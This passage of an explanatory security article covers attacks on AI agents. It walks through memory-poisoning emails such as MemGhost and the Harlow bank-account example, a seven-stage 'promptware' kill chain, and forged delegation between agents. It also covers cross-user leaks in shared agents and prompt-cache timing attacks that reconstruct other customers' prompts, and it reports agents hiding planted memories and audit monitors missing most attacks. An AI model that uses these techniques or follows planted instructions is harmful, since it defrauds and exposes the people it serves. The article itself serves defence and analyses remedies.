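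The email contained no command, so a detector that looks for injected instructions would find nothing. In *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory*, Dash, Ge and colleagues (2026) call this a weak-signal attack and distinguish four ways in which content gets into long-term memory. The content may include an explicit instruction to remember something. The agent may have a general policy of saving whatever seems important, as in this case. The harness may compress a long conversation into memory, and an attacker can repeat a claim until it looks important enough to keep. Or the agent may turn a finished task into a reusable skill, including any step the attacker inserted. Some agents also revise their skills after each use and treat every step that ran without an error as validated, so a malicious step can become more entrenched over time.

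The source of a claim gets lost because the model writes the note from its whole context and can't reliably tell which part the claim came from. Dash and colleagues found that agents typically store what the model decides to save without checking it first.

### Why checking each session fails

Thursday's session reads only what the owner typed, the order list and the agent's notes. It passes Meta's Rule of Two because, although it has access to private data and can change state, it seems to process no untrusted input. Monday's session might pass too, if it could read email and write notes but not open the firm's records. Together they still let a stranger's text influence a payment through the notes. A design that fixes the plan before reading any email has the same gap if its planner receives the saved note as trusted background. To close the gap, the harness has to treat a session that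 loads an entry derived from an email as one that has read the email, however long ago the email arrived.

The delay also makes attacks harder to detect in testing. Homeland Security Newswire's *AI Agents Can Now Remember and Hackers Can “Poison” Their Memories* describes a study of 2,614 simulated attack runs on agents with memory. If an attack shifted the agent's behaviour slowly or waited for a trigger, evaluations that looked only at individual steps could miss it until its effects appeared in later interactions.

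Persistence can turn a small risk per night into a large one overall. Suppose an attack succeeds on any given night with an independent probability *q*. If each success ends with its session, the expected number of compromised nights out of *N* is *qN*. If each success leaves an entry that affects that night and every later one, the expected number is

Σ (1 − (1 − *q*)^*t*), summed over nights *t* = 1 to *N*.

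If *q* is 1%, an agent that runs for 100 nights would be compromised on about 37 of them instead of one. The 1% is invented, and a stored entry won't influence every session, but the ratio shows why removing bad entries matters as well as keeping them out.

### How much access the attacker needs

Early research assumed that attackers had a lot of access. *Benign Alone, Harmful Together* (2026) compares two well-known attacks, AgentPoison and MINJA. AgentPoison assumes that the attacker can insert or change memory entries directly. Someone with that access hardly needs to trick the agent, so AgentPoison shows what a corrupted memory store can do but not how an outsider would corrupt it.

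MINJA's attacker only sends the agent ordinary queries. This is realistic when several people share an agent and its memory, but not when only the owner can message it. TechRadar's *Experts find AI agents can be tricked into 'remembering' fake facts* reports success rates of over 95% for planting the entry and over 70% for the whole attack, but adds that these may be optimistic because the test conditions were idealised. For this reason, *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (2026) re-examines the attack on agents that handle health records, where a poisoned memory could lead an agent to return the wrong patient's file.

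An attacker may not need access to an agent to plant instructions in its memory. In 2024 Johann Rehberger planted instructions in ChatGPT's long-term memory through an untrusted web page or document. From then on, the ChatGPT app for macOS sent the user's conversations to his server by loading an invisible image whose address contained the text. Christodorescu and colleagues, who include Rehberger, identify two faults: data from an untrusted origin entered a store that the agent presumably trusted, and private information could leave through an unauthorised channel.

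OpenAI's fix addressed only the second fault. It added a check on the addresses ChatGPT may contact, which makes it harder to get data out. According to The Hacker News' *New MemGhost Attack Plants Persistent False Memories in AI Agents* (2026), untrusted content could still write to memory. That may be enough for an attacker who wants to mislead the user and doesn't need to get data out.

### Promptware

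Brodt, Feldman and colleagues argue in *The Promptware Kill Chain* (2026) that "prompt injection" is no longer an adequate name for attacks like this. They propose "promptware" for prompts that behave like malware, and divide an attack into seven stages: getting text into the model's context, overcoming the model's refusals, exploring what the application can reach, persisting, receiving new orders from the attacker, spreading to other systems, and doing the intended harm. An attack can skip stages, but it can't receive new orders over time without persisting. In October 2024, for example, a demonstration against ChatGPT stored an instruction to keep fetching commands from a page on GitHub. The attacker could then change the attack without planting anything again.

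They distinguish two forms of persistence. A poisoned document in a retrieval database or mailbox becomes active only when a search brings it up, whereas a memory entry that the application loads every time is always in the context. The thief's note about Harlow could be either, depending on how the agent stores its notes.

Brodt and colleagues reviewed 36 incidents and studies from February 2023 to January 2026. By their classification, persistence featured in none of the three from 2023, five of the 12 from 2024 and 12 of the 21 since then. The paper's list of incidents supports the abstract's figure of at least 21 attacks with four or more stages, rather than the introduction's figure of at least 15. These were prominent cases, many of them researchers' demonstrations, so they show that longer attacks have become possible but don't measure how often criminals use them. The malware comparison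 is still useful to a defender, because an injection that gets past the model can still fail at a later stage.

### One email, one false memory

The most detailed test of an outsider's chances is MemGhost, an attack that Zhang, Zhao and colleagues presented in *When Claws Remember but Do Not Tell* (July 2026). Their attacker can send only one email and sees no response. He knows that the victim uses a personal agent, but not which model it runs on or what its memory contains. He can practise on an imitation of the agent beforehand, though, and Zhang and colleagues used one to train a model that writes the emails.

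The researchers built 108 cases and kept 56 for testing. In each case, the agent processed an inbox containing ordinary messages and an attacker's email meant to plant a false memory. In a later session, the agent was asked a question related to that memory. One false memory was that the user's daily limit on Zelle, a payment service, had risen to $10,000. An attack counted as a full success only if the agent saved the false memory, gave the user no sign of it, and behaved differently in the later session.

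| Agent and model | Background run | User sees the reply | User also asks what the agent did |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw, GPT-5.4 | 87.5% | 75.0% | 1.8% |
| Hermes, GPT-5.4 | 82.1% | 51.8% | 3.6% |
| Claude Code SDK, Sonnet 4.6 | 71.4% | 48.2% | 23.2% |
| Claude Code SDK, Sonnet 4.5 | 80.4% | 71.4% | 19.6% |

The last column shows the results of adding one sentence to the user's request, asking the agent to report what it checked and what actions it took. Zhang and colleagues emphasise that the attack sometimes still works, but on OpenClaw the sentence removed nearly all of the full successes. It mostly exposed the false memories rather than preventing them. The agents still saved them in 34% to 95% of cases, so the user would have to read the report and delete the entry, and during an overnight run nobody asks for a report.

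Three existing defences did poorly, and none of them controls what may enter memory. An input filter missed 92% of the emails. Meta-SecAlign, the injection-resistant model that adaptive attacks had already beaten, saved the false memory 49% of the time. A monitor that audits the agent's whole run missed 93% of attacks on OpenClaw and 40% on the Claude Code SDK agent.

The tests started with the email already in the inbox, so they didn't cover spam filters. Each test also began with a clean workspace and didn't follow the memory over weeks of use, when older entries might have contradicted it. Yechao Zhang later told The Hacker News that the team had sent the emails between ordinary Gmail accounts. Some went to spam, but more than half of the cases still ended with the false memory saved and no explicit notice to the user. This result isn't in the original paper and doesn't cover the memory's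 effect on later sessions.

OpenClaw objected that the paper hadn't tested its recommended set-up, in which a separate agent without memory, file or shell tools reads untrusted email and passes on only a summary. It also pointed to a public challenge in which thousands of emails failed to extract a secret from an agent running on Claude Opus 4.6, a model the paper had left out because of cost. That challenge tested data theft rather than planting a believable fact. OpenClaw's policy doesn't count MemGhost as a vulnerability because the agent uses its own permitted memory tool, but OpenClaw is considering source records, logs and confirmation prompts for memories from outside sources.

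*When Agents Remember Too Much* (Torres, Shrestha and Misra, 2026) studies an attack even closer to the Harlow example. An email falsely claims that a colleague's address has changed, and the agent later sends that colleague's mail to the attacker. Across five agents and four models, the agents stored about 98% of the planted content, and the stored content influenced later behaviour about 60% of the time. The attacker only needs to be able to send a message, though an insider who knows colleagues' names and current projects can write a more convincing one.

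Dash and colleagues also assume an outsider without special access, but report an average attack success rate of only about 50% on OpenClaw and Hermes. The studies used different attacks and agents, so the rates aren't directly comparable. Part of the gap is probably due to how much the agents save. Torres and colleagues observe that agents with long-term memory tend to keep every interaction, and Dash and colleagues found that agents that write and retrieve memories more readily are easier to exploit.

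### Source labels and review

A source label records where an entry came from, when the agent saved it and whether the owner confirmed it. The harness should attach the label, since a hijacked model could label an entry as the owner's. The label also has to carry over when an entry is copied or summarised. As in FIDES, an entry is untrusted if any of the content used to produce it is untrusted.

Forcepoint, a security company, proposes adding a risk score to such labels, TechRadar reports. Phrases such as "from now on" raise the score, as does a vendor the agent hasn't seen before, and bank details get extra weight whatever their source. If a new entry contradicts an old one, the agent holds it until the user confirms it. The agent would therefore hold the thief's note for the owner to confirm, provided it already had Harlow's real account number. With a new supplier, there would be no old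 entry to contradict, and only the extra weight for bank details might stop the note.

The invoice agent learns almost everything from email, so strict labelling would mark most of its memory as untrusted. Storing those entries would be of little use if the agent could never act on them. A workable policy sets restrictions according to what an entry can affect. The agent might use, without a check, a supplier's delivery days or the name of a new contact for routine enquiries, but use an account number or a permission only after somebody has verified it by some means other than email.

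A person can review any memory drawn from the email before it is stored. Christodorescu and colleagues recommend sanitising new memories or at least having a person check them, and note that some agents suggest memories instead of saving them automatically. After an overnight run, the owner would find these suggestions waiting alongside the payment drafts, which would give her more items that she might approve without reading.

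Reviewing entries one at a time can also miss harmful combinations. EvoBreak, the attack in *Benign Alone, Harmful Together*, uses several tasks and stored experiences that each look harmless on their own. The thief could similarly persuade the agent to save "Harlow now bills through Northgate Services" and, a month later, Northgate's account number. The owner might approve both without noticing that together they redirect payments meant for Harlow.

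Torres and colleagues propose automating the review. Their defence uses a policy with three levels of strictness to decide what to save, and an optional screen checks entries again when the agent retrieves them. They report that the defence greatly reduces successful attacks with little loss of usefulness. But they measured usefulness with their own test, and attackers who adapt to the defence may succeed more often.

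### Separate stores, expiry and rollback

OpenClaw's separate reader can't write to the main memory, but it could still repeat the false claim about Harlow's bank in its summary. A stricter separation is better for account numbers. The owner keeps them in a list that the operating system lets the agent read but not change. Christodorescu and colleagues recommend the same for security-critical settings. The drawback is that the owner has to enter every new supplier and every genuine change of bank herself.

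Expiry limits how long a bad entry can do harm. In the earlier calculation, letting every entry expire after seven nights would reduce the expected number of compromised nights from 37 to about seven. It would also make the agent forget legitimate information after a week, unless the owner confirmed it. Information has to keep its original expiry date when the agent copies it into a new summary. If copying restarts the clock, the information may never expire.

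Rollback means restoring the store to an earlier copy. Suppose the thief's email arrived on 3 March and the owner discovers the fraud on 20 June. Restoring the copy from 2 March would remove the false note, but also more than three months of correct ones. If each entry were labelled with its source, she could instead delete the entries that came from that email and anything the agent derived from them. The deletion would need to cover skills, settings and scheduled tasks, since any of these could put the false note back.

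There is little evidence on how well such a clean-up works. Chen and colleagues, who reviewed 50 papers, list the integrity of persistent memory and the withdrawal of permissions among the areas that research covers weakly. Restoring the agent's memory also won't reverse a payment already sent to the thief, so the owner would still have to call her bank.

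## Several users of one agent

The owner and two employees can all message the invoice agent on the rented server. Whether that is safe depends on what each of them is allowed to know about the others' work.

The simplest arrangement is a team whose members trust one another and may all see and do whatever the agent can, such as two partners who run a firm together. Either partner could cause an accident, but neither needs the agent to withhold information from the other.

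More often, the users work for the same firm and mean each other no harm, but they have different rights. The sales manager, for example, should not read the warehouse's pay sheet. A team whose members trust each other can still need access rules, because each person's rights depend on what they need for the job.

Users who are hostile to each other, such as two competing firms on one hosted service, may try to get at each other's data. A control that keeps honest colleagues from seeing each other's data by accident may not stop a deliberate attempt.

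### Borrowed authority

A tool-using agent acts with its own credentials. If the sales manager asks it to open a file, the file server checks the permissions of the agent's account, not the manager's. Anyone who can message the agent therefore acts with its permissions, as the user of Hardy's compiler did.

A shared agent needs enough access to serve all its users. If the owner, the sales manager and the warehouse manager may each read a different set of files, the agent's account must be able to read all of them, and each of the three can then reach any of those files by asking. Adding a user who needs further access widens the access of everyone else. Telling the model to keep pay secret from the sales department wouldn't reliably prevent this.

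Harnesses keep users' conversations apart by giving each one a session identifier, which determines which history to load and where to send the reply. OpenClaw calls its version, the session key, a "routing selector, not an authorization token", because it selects a conversation without giving anyone permission to read it. Authorisation needs a fact that the caller can't simply supply, such as which account logged in, and a rule about what that account may read.

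Two repaired flaws in OpenClaw show what happens when software confuses the two. The Hacker News' *Four OpenClaw Flaws Enable Data Theft, Privilege Escalation, and Persistence* (2026) describes a flag that let a program on the same machine identify itself as the owner. OpenClaw didn't check the flag against the login, so the program could gain control of the gateway's configuration and scheduled jobs. Since the fix, OpenClaw issues different tokens to owners and other callers, and identifies the owner only by the token.

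The other flaw affected shared installations with operator roles. Someone who knew the key of another person's draft conversation could read its messages. According to OpenClaw's *Release notes*, version 2026.9.2 checks whether the caller has permission to see the draft, and checks again after loading it in case that permission has changed.

### OpenClaw's session and messaging defaults

OpenClaw gives its agents session tools, which list conversations, send messages into them, and read and search their transcripts. By default, an agent outside a sandbox can use these tools on every conversation on the gateway, including those of other agents and users. A sandboxed agent can reach only its own session and those it started, but agents outside the sandbox can still read its transcripts.

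The default used to be narrower. In February 2026, GitHub Advisory Database's *OpenClaw session tool visibility hardening and Telegram webhook secret fallback* (2026) rated similar access to sessions as a moderate vulnerability when an agent's users were not equally trusted. The fix limited each agent by default to its current session and the sessions it had started. OpenClaw's *Session tools* documentation from June lists the same default.

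Version 2026.9.2 then changed the default visibility setting from "agent" to "all" and turned on messaging between agents, which widened access for every operator who had left the settings alone. (The release notes give the old default as "agent", which is already wider than the June default, so either the default changed in between or one of the pages is out of date.) On a shared gateway, the new defaults give agents access to other people's conversations. The notes tell operators of shared gateways to review these settings before upgrading.

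OpenClaw doesn't consider the new defaults a vulnerability, because it treats each gateway as a single trust boundary. If everyone on a gateway is allowed to see everything, reading a colleague's session doesn't cross that boundary. The defaults also let agents cooperate without setup. OpenClaw's audit command lists these defaults as information for an ordinary gateway with several agents, and warns only if it finds signs of a trust boundary inside the gateway.

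This reasoning is sound for the two partners. It fails when users have different rights, because the boundary between them then lies inside the gateway. Even in a team whose members are honest and trust each other completely, the wide default increases the damage an attack can do, because an agent hijacked by a stranger's email can search everyone's conversations.

Operators can give teammates named roles, which limit what each person's connection may do. OpenClaw describes these roles as guardrails for collaboration, not as isolation between tenants. People who log in with a shared token or password count as one owner, so they can't be given different roles. In May 2026, OpenClaw added rules that restrict tools based on who sent the message. Such a rule could deny the session tools to requests from the sales manager, but only if the operator anticipated the need for it.

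### How one department learns another's salaries

Suppose the firm has grown, and its warehouse and sales departments now share the invoice agent. The warehouse's pay sheet is on the firm's file server, and only the owner, the warehouse manager and the agent's account can open it.

1. The warehouse manager asks the agent to check an invoice from the firm's payroll bureau against the pay sheet. The file server lets the agent's account open the sheet, and the agent lists the staff and their salaries in its reply.
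2. A week later the sales manager asks, in his own chat, why the bureau's invoice has gone up.
3. The agent searches earlier conversations for the bureau's name, which the gateway permits by default.
4. It finds the warehouse manager's conversation and explains that two new drivers have joined, at £34,000 and £37,000.

Every system followed its access rules. An authorised account opened the pay sheet, and the gateway let an agent use a permitted tool. Nobody planted an instruction, and the sales manager asked a reasonable question. The rule that sales staff may not see warehouse pay existed only on the file server, and nothing applied it to the copy in the transcript.

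According to the June documentation, OpenClaw's transcript reader removes text that looks like a password and leaves out tool results unless the agent requests them. Neither measure would hide the salaries, because they are ordinary numbers in the agent's own reply.

OpenClaw's *Configuration* sets out four levels of visibility. Applied to this example, they determine whether an agent outside a sandbox could reach the warehouse manager's conversation while it works for the sales manager:

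| Visibility setting | Both departments use one agent | Each department has its own agent |
|---|---|---|
| "all" (the default) | Yes | Yes, unless the operator restricts access between agents |
| "agent" | Yes | No |
| "tree" | Only from the agent's main session | No |
| "self" | No | No |

The name "agent" could easily mislead an operator who wants to keep users separate, since it covers everyone who uses the same agent. Another setting gives each person a separate context for direct messages, but it doesn't restrict the session tools either.

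Operators can also list the agents that may contact one another, but an empty list permits every pair. Deleting an agent removes its name from the list, so if the operator deletes the only agent left on it, all the remaining agents can contact each other.

Even the strictest setting protects only the transcripts. The sales manager could still ask the agent to open the pay sheet itself, and the file server would again receive the request from an authorised account.

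### Memory, service accounts and connectors

The agent's memory can also reveal a salary to another user. If the agent saves "new drivers start at £34,000" as a useful fact, it may load that fact in a later session with someone else. In OpenClaw, memory search covers the whole agent, so two users of the same agent could draw on the same memories even if their sessions were isolated from each other.

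Retrieval databases have a similar problem. A program that indexes the firm's documents usually needs an account that can read all of them. Unless the program also copies each document's permissions, the database holds the warehouse's pay sheet with no record of who may see it. Memory poisoning also affects more people in a shared store, since one person's false claim may appear in everyone's answers.

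The agent's account on the file server is a service account, which belongs to a program rather than a person. When all the users' requests arrive under that account, the server can't apply each user's access rights, and its log shows only that the agent opened the file. *AgentKernel* (Zou, Guo and colleagues, 2026), which proposes an operating-system layer for agents, makes the more general point that an agent may present valid credentials while the operating system has no way to tell who authorised the chain of requests behind them. If the sales manager's agent asks the warehouse's agent for a figure, the server can identify only the warehouse's agent, which is two steps removed from the manager who wanted the figure.

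A connector, a service through which agents reach another company's product, may serve thousands of unrelated firms. For each request, it must identify the firm and search only that firm's records. If the code omits this restriction in even one place, or stores answers by question without recording which firm they belong to, one firm can receive another's data.

In June 2025 Asana, which sells work-management software, warned customers that a bug in its hosted connector for AI agents could have exposed one organisation's information to the connector's users in other organisations. Asana took the connector offline to repair it. The bug was not the result of an attack, and customers could have done little about it except avoid using the connector.

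### Messages between agents

Agents that work together pass on requests as well as facts. OpenClaw marks a message from another session as not coming from a user, so that the receiving agent treats it as data rather than as a direct instruction from a person. Such a mark helps only if the model treats the message accordingly, and it doesn't establish whether the sender was authorized to make the request. After the first answer, the two agents can exchange up to five more turns by default. Anthropic's *Week 32 · August 3–7, 2026* (2026) announces messages between sessions in Claude Code as well.

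In *Evaluating Authorization and Trust Boundaries in Agentic Orchestration Frameworks*, Lazer, Gupta and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when nothing else checks such requests. They ran 12 experiments on four frameworks for connecting models, tools and agents: LangChain, LangGraph, AutoGen and OpenClaw. All four used OpenAI's GPT-4o mini.

In one experiment, a project summary contained an attacker's request to read a protected file and a false claim of administrative authority. The first agent rewrote the request as a clearly worded task for a second agent, which had access to the file and put the secret in its report. This happened in all four frameworks tested. When the system first checked whether the sending agent had the right to delegate the task, the request never reached an agent that could carry it out, and nothing leaked.

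In another experiment, the attack used a forged approval from a reviewer. In every framework, an agent that relied on the text of the message created a file without authorisation. The attack failed when a separate reviewer issued a structured record of what it had approved and a coordinator checked the request against that record before anything ran.

Limiting the first agent's own tools did not prevent the attack. Lazer and colleagues gave encoded text to a component that could only decode it, and whose output went automatically to a second component that could create files. In three frameworks, the second component created the file the attacker had asked for. In LangChain, it created a file with the wrong name because of a decoding error.

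The two memory experiments measured how often agents repeated false claims. When Lazer and colleagues inserted the claims into the conversation history, the agents repeated them in 66.9% of answers on OpenClaw, 78.0% on LangChain, 92.6% on LangGraph and 92.8% on AutoGen. The agents never made the claims in control runs without the insertion. The rates were lower when the claims were in a long-term store, between 45.1% and 49.3%.

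The long-term figures are hard to interpret. Of the 156 records in the store, 72 were false, a far larger share than most attackers could plant. The agents also answered only 24% to 33% of the clean questions correctly. The "false poison rate" ranged from 18% to 25%. The name suggests that this is the share of unpoisoned answers that the scoring wrongly counted as poisoned. If so, the attack's real effect was smaller than the headline rates.

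Neither memory experiment tested whether one user's data reached another user. They are relevant to shared agents only because anyone who can write to a common memory can influence the answers that others get. The tests of messages between agents are more directly relevant, but their identical results across frameworks are partly due to the test design, since the vulnerable versions were built without checks and the protected versions included checks written for the application. The tests therefore show where a check has to go but provide little evidence about which framework is safest. Lazer and colleagues also used a single small model and didn't test login credentials or company identity systems in any depth, though a firm with several users would rely on both.

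### What the remedies cost

One fix is for the agent to access the file server with a credential issued for the current user, so that the server applies that user's rights. If the sales manager then asks for the pay sheet, the server itself denies the request.

To set up this per-user authorisation, each person has to connect their own account to each service, and the service has to accept such delegated credentials. The harness must also keep one user's credential out of another user's session. An overnight job has no current user, so the owner must decide whose permissions it should use. In a group chat with both managers, the agent could safely use only what both are allowed to read, which may be too little to answer the question.

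Per-user authorisation protects the original file but not copies already in a transcript or the agent's memory. To protect those copies, the firm needs to filter what the agent retrieves. Each stored passage carries a list of permitted readers. Before any text reaches the model, ordinary code removes passages whose list does not include the current user.

The main difficulty with filters is keeping the lists correct. If an employee loses access to a folder on Monday and the index updates only on Sundays, he can still read its contents through the agent for six days. If summaries inherit their sources' restrictions, as in FIDES, fewer people can use a summary that combines more sources. Filters can also make answers worse. If a search picks the ten best passages and then removes the forbidden ones, a user who may read a fifth of the store gets two passages on average, assuming permission is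 unrelated to relevance. Filtering before the search avoids this, but the database has to support it. Filters also govern only what the agent reads, so a user can still have it change a record that he couldn't change himself.

Full separation gives every tenant a complete agent system. OpenClaw advises this for users who don't trust each other. Its experimental Fleet tool puts each tenant's gateway in a container with separate stored data, credentials, workspace, chat accounts and network. *ADR-002* (2026), a design record from another project that hosts OpenClaw, records the choice of one gateway per tenant over a shared one, partly because business customers need strong isolation for compliance. Trilogy AI's *From Multi-Tier to Multi-Tenant* describes a system on Amazon's cloud in which each user has their own container, storage volume, secrets and web address.

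The operator therefore has to run, upgrade and monitor a separate gateway for each tenant. Fleet has no shared chat account or shared router for incoming messages, so each tenant also needs a separate bot. It has no self-service portal either, so the operator has to handle administration. Containers on one machine still share hardware, and OpenClaw recommends separate virtual or physical machines for hostile tenants, which adds to the cost.

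Separation also removes much of the benefit of sharing. The sales department's agent could no longer tell a customer that the warehouse had received the goods unless somebody built a channel between the two gateways and controlled what went through it. Separate gateways also achieve little if both use the same account on the file server, because the sales department's agent could still open the pay sheet.

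Competing firms have good reason to pay for full separation, because checks inside one gateway would have to withstand people looking for flaws like the forged owner flag. Two departments of one firm need to share most of their data, so per-user credentials and retrieval filters usually suit them better. Until those are in place, the owner can remove the agent's access to the pay sheet, delete the transcript and any notes that mention salaries, and have the warehouse manager check the payroll bureau's invoice himself.

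## Shared machines, model servers and software

Separate gateways keep tenants' conversations and memories apart, but the tenants may still share machines, model servers and software, each of which has its own adversary. The invoice agent runs on a rented server that also hosts other firms' agents, sends its requests to a model that thousands of customers use, and has a harness made largely of code that strangers publish.

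| Shared layer | Adversary | Isolation that should hold |
|---|---|---|
| Model server | Another customer of the service | One customer's text never affects another's reply |
| Cache on that server | A customer who studies the replies to their own requests | Nobody can learn what others have sent |
| Container host | A tenant, or a tenant's hijacked agent, running code | The code can't reach other tenants' files, memory or credentials |
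| Network services, such as queues and databases | A tenant who reaches the service from inside | Each tenant sees only its own records |
| Software packages | Anyone who can publish a new version | Only code that the maintainers intended runs |

The first four adversaries may need only an ordinary account. The company that owns the rented server's hardware controls the layer beneath all the others, so its staff could in principle read everything on the server.

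### What a key-value cache stores

For every token it reads, a language model computes two lists of numbers, called a key and a value. When it processes a later token, it computes a third list, the query, and compares it with the earlier keys to decide how much each earlier token matters. It then adds up the values in those proportions. For a query *q*, keys *k*ᵢ and values *v*ᵢ, the result is

Σ *w*ᵢ*v*ᵢ, where *w*ᵢ is proportional to exp(*q* · *k*ᵢ / √*d*)

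and *d* is the length of each key. (A real model does this many times in parallel and in many layers.) Recomputing all the keys and values for each new token would be very slow, so the server keeps them in a key-value cache.

In chat models, a token's key and value depend only on that token and the ones before it. If two requests begin with the same 3,000 tokens, their first 3,000 keys and values are identical, regardless of who sent the requests. Providers use the term prompt caching for computing these keys and values once and reusing them, which the server can't do if the requests differ at the first token.

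Reuse makes the reply start sooner because the server has to process only the rest of the request. For a request of *n* tokens whose first *m* match a stored prefix, the time to the first token of the reply is roughly

*T* ≈ *a* + *b*(*n* − *m*)

where *a* covers fixed delays and *b* is the time per new token. Agents benefit more than most programs, since a harness sends the whole conversation again at every step. Willison (2026) quotes a developer of Claude Code who says that prompt caching is what makes long-running agents feasible.

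### How timing reveals a guess

Suppose a competitor of the invoice firm uses the same model service, and the service shares one cache among all its customers. The competitor has obtained three drafts of a supply contract, each 4,000 tokens long, and wants to know which one the firm is negotiating. The firm's harness puts the same published instructions at the start of every request, so he can copy them and add a draft. If fixed delays take 250 milliseconds and each new token adds 0.14, a new draft should take about 810 milliseconds and a cached one about 250. These response times, in milliseconds, are invented:

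| Text after the published instructions | Monday | Tuesday | Wednesday |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random words | 805 | 870 | 790 |
| Draft A | 840 | 785 | 825 |
| Draft B | 265 | 290 | 815 |
| Draft C | 795 | 850 | 835 |

Somebody who shares the cache evidently sent Draft B shortly before the tests on Monday and Tuesday. Wednesday's slow reply doesn't show that the firm has dropped the draft, because the cache entry may have expired or the request may have gone to a machine that didn't hold it. The competitor can't tell who sent the draft. Since his own request puts the draft in the cache, a second test a minute later would be fast whatever the firm had done.

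The difference is clearer in some set-ups than in others. *CacheSolidarity* (Pennas, Papaioannou and colleagues, 2026) measured it on several models and found that it grew with longer prefixes and larger models, and shrank on faster hardware. On a busy server, queuing time hid the difference almost completely.

An attacker can also confirm a document they already have much more easily than they can read an unknown one. To read unknown text, they have to start from a known beginning and guess one token at a time. In the example above, a correct guess would save 0.14 milliseconds, far less than the random variation between replies.

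### Reconstructing prompts in the laboratory

*I Know What You Asked*, a paper by Wu, Zhang and colleagues presented at the NDSS security conference in February 2025, reports that in SGLang, open-source software for running models, the order of replies gives a clearer signal than millisecond differences in response time. When requests are waiting, SGLang first serves those that match the longest stored prefix. A correct guess matches one more token than the wrong ones, which changes the order of the replies.

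The attacker in this study is an ordinary user with no access to the server. He knows how it schedules requests and splits text into tokens, and he can send unlimited requests. He also runs his own copy of the same model to suggest likely next words. The experiments used a Llama 2 model with 13 billion parameters on a single graphics processor.

Wu and colleagues report a 95% success rate for an attacker with no background knowledge, but this includes prompts recovered only in part. Of 180 fill-in-the-blank prompts from a commercial marketplace, the attack recovered 56 completely and 102 partly. It did better on 1,000 simple instructions, recovering 899 completely. The rate was 99% when the attacker already knew the template and wanted only what the user had typed into it. In one case, the attacker learned a user's gender, age, weight and height with 60 requests.

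Over 90% of tokens took fewer than ten guesses, but unusual words took many more. The first part of "Frankish" took 4,093 requests without background knowledge and 24 with it. An account number is also hard to guess from context, though each digit has fewer possible values than a word in a sentence.

These success rates come from tests with a single user sending prompts. In a separate simulation, the attack recovered much shorter pieces once more than 200 people were using the server, because their requests pushed the target out of memory sooner. Wu and colleagues didn't test a cloud service, which would also spread requests over many machines. They conclude that the attack works only if stored entries last, customers can observe when entries are reused, and the attacker can send many requests.

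### Tests of commercial services

Gu, Li and colleagues (*Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs*, 2025) looked for the second of these conditions at 17 commercial providers in September and October 2024, using their own accounts as both victim and attacker. For each service, they collected 250 response times for prompts that shared a beginning with an earlier one and 250 for completely new prompts. They reported caching only if a difference as large as the one between the two sets of times would arise by chance less than once in 100 million tests.

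Gu and colleagues detected caching at eight providers, and at seven of those a customer could get a faster reply because a stranger's prompt was in the cache. OpenAI was one of the seven because of an embedding model, which turns text into numbers for searching. Its chat model shared cached entries only within a customer's organisation, as did Anthropic's. The researchers didn't try to reconstruct anybody's prompt. After they told the providers, at least five made changes, such as ending sharing between organisations.

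The changes seem to have lasted at some providers. Fireworks was among the seven providers in 2024, but *CacheProbe* (Fahey, 2026) tested one model each at Fireworks, OpenAI and Groq in late 2025 and found no cache sharing between separate accounts.

### Gateways that pool their customers

Fahey then repeated his tests through OpenRouter, a gateway that sells access to many providers' models through one account. Sharing between customers reappeared for all three providers. OpenRouter has separate logins for its customers but normally forwards their requests under its own credentials, so each provider treats them as one customer and correctly isolates that customer from everyone else. This is the same problem as with the service account. The sharing disappeared when customers supplied their own provider keys.

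An attacker may not need to measure response times, because many services charge less for cached input and report how many tokens of each request came from the cache. Groq's token counts showed that another customer's prompt had been reused every time, although the timing difference fell short of Fahey's statistical threshold. OpenAI's counts showed reuse only 4.8% of the time.

Sun, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *KeyPooling*, used those reported counts to find where gateways lose track of the customer. Their test has four steps, in which two researchers' accounts stand for Alice and Bob:

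1. Alice sends a long random text, which should match nothing.
2. Bob sends the same text.
3. Alice sends it again, to check that the cache is working.
4. Bob sends a different random text, to check that the cache doesn't report matches for everything.

With perfect isolation, only the third request would reuse any tokens. On five open-source gateways connected to OpenAI through one shared credential, the four requests reused 0, 1,408, 1,408 and 0 tokens, respectively, so Bob could tell from his reply that somebody had sent Alice's text. The same happened with Anthropic's models. By default, none of the five gateways assigned customers to separate provider credentials.

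They also tested the models that OpenRouter's customers used most in a week of summer 2026. They found reuse across accounts for 12 of 28, which together carried about a third of the eligible traffic. Most of the rest gave inconclusive results or went untested. Fahey had reported the problem to OpenRouter in November 2025.

Reading unknown text through a gateway is possible but much harder. On one live route, Sun and colleagues recovered eight consecutive words from a prompt they had planted. The attacker knew that each word was one of four, so there were 65,536 possible sequences. This shows that an attacker can build each guess on the previous ones, but a real email offers far more choices at every step. Rate limits and route changes can make such an attack fail, although neither is meant to keep customers apart.

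Long, published instructions make agents more exposed than other software. Providers store only prompt prefixes above a minimum length, often 1,024 tokens, and an attacker must reproduce the prefix exactly. All 17 sets of published instructions that Sun and colleagues collected from Claude Code, Cursor and OpenCode were long enough to be stored.

### What cache isolation costs

A rough calculation with OpenAI's current prices shows what is at stake. Storing a prefix costs 1.25 times the normal input price for 30 minutes, and reading it back usually costs 0.1 times. Suppose ten customers of a gateway each send ten requests within that time, all with the same beginning. The cost of that shared beginning, in units of processing it once, would be:

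- 100 with no caching;
- 21.5 with a separate cache for each customer, since each pays for one write and nine reads;
- 11.15 with one shared cache, which needs a single write.

Separate caches therefore nearly double the cost of the shared part but keep most of the saving. They suit agents because agents send many requests in a row. If ten customers sent one request each, a shared cache would save 78.5% and separate caches would save nothing.

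Several designs try to recover the difference. In *Governing the KV Cache*, Addagada (2026) mixes a secret value for each customer into the labels the server uses to find stored entries, so that identical texts from different customers never match. If the secret is added only where customers' prompts start to differ, an estimated 93% of the benefit of caching remains. Sun and colleagues also propose separating customers only after the public instructions, and calculate from 5,713 recorded request events that this would raise costs by 1.7% to 2.5%. In both designs, someone must decide where the public part ends. A firm whose standing instructions are secret would need the split to come before them.

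Other defences leave the cache shared until something looks suspicious. CacheSolidarity marks prefixes that several users reuse and isolates only what follows them. In its own tests, it achieved up to 70% more reuse and 30% lower delays than a separate cache for every user. *Mirage* (2026) disguises the response times of a prefix once requests for it look like an attack. These methods should slow honest users less than separate caches do. Unlike separate caches, however, they depend on recognising the attacker, who can study the detector and change his pattern of requests.

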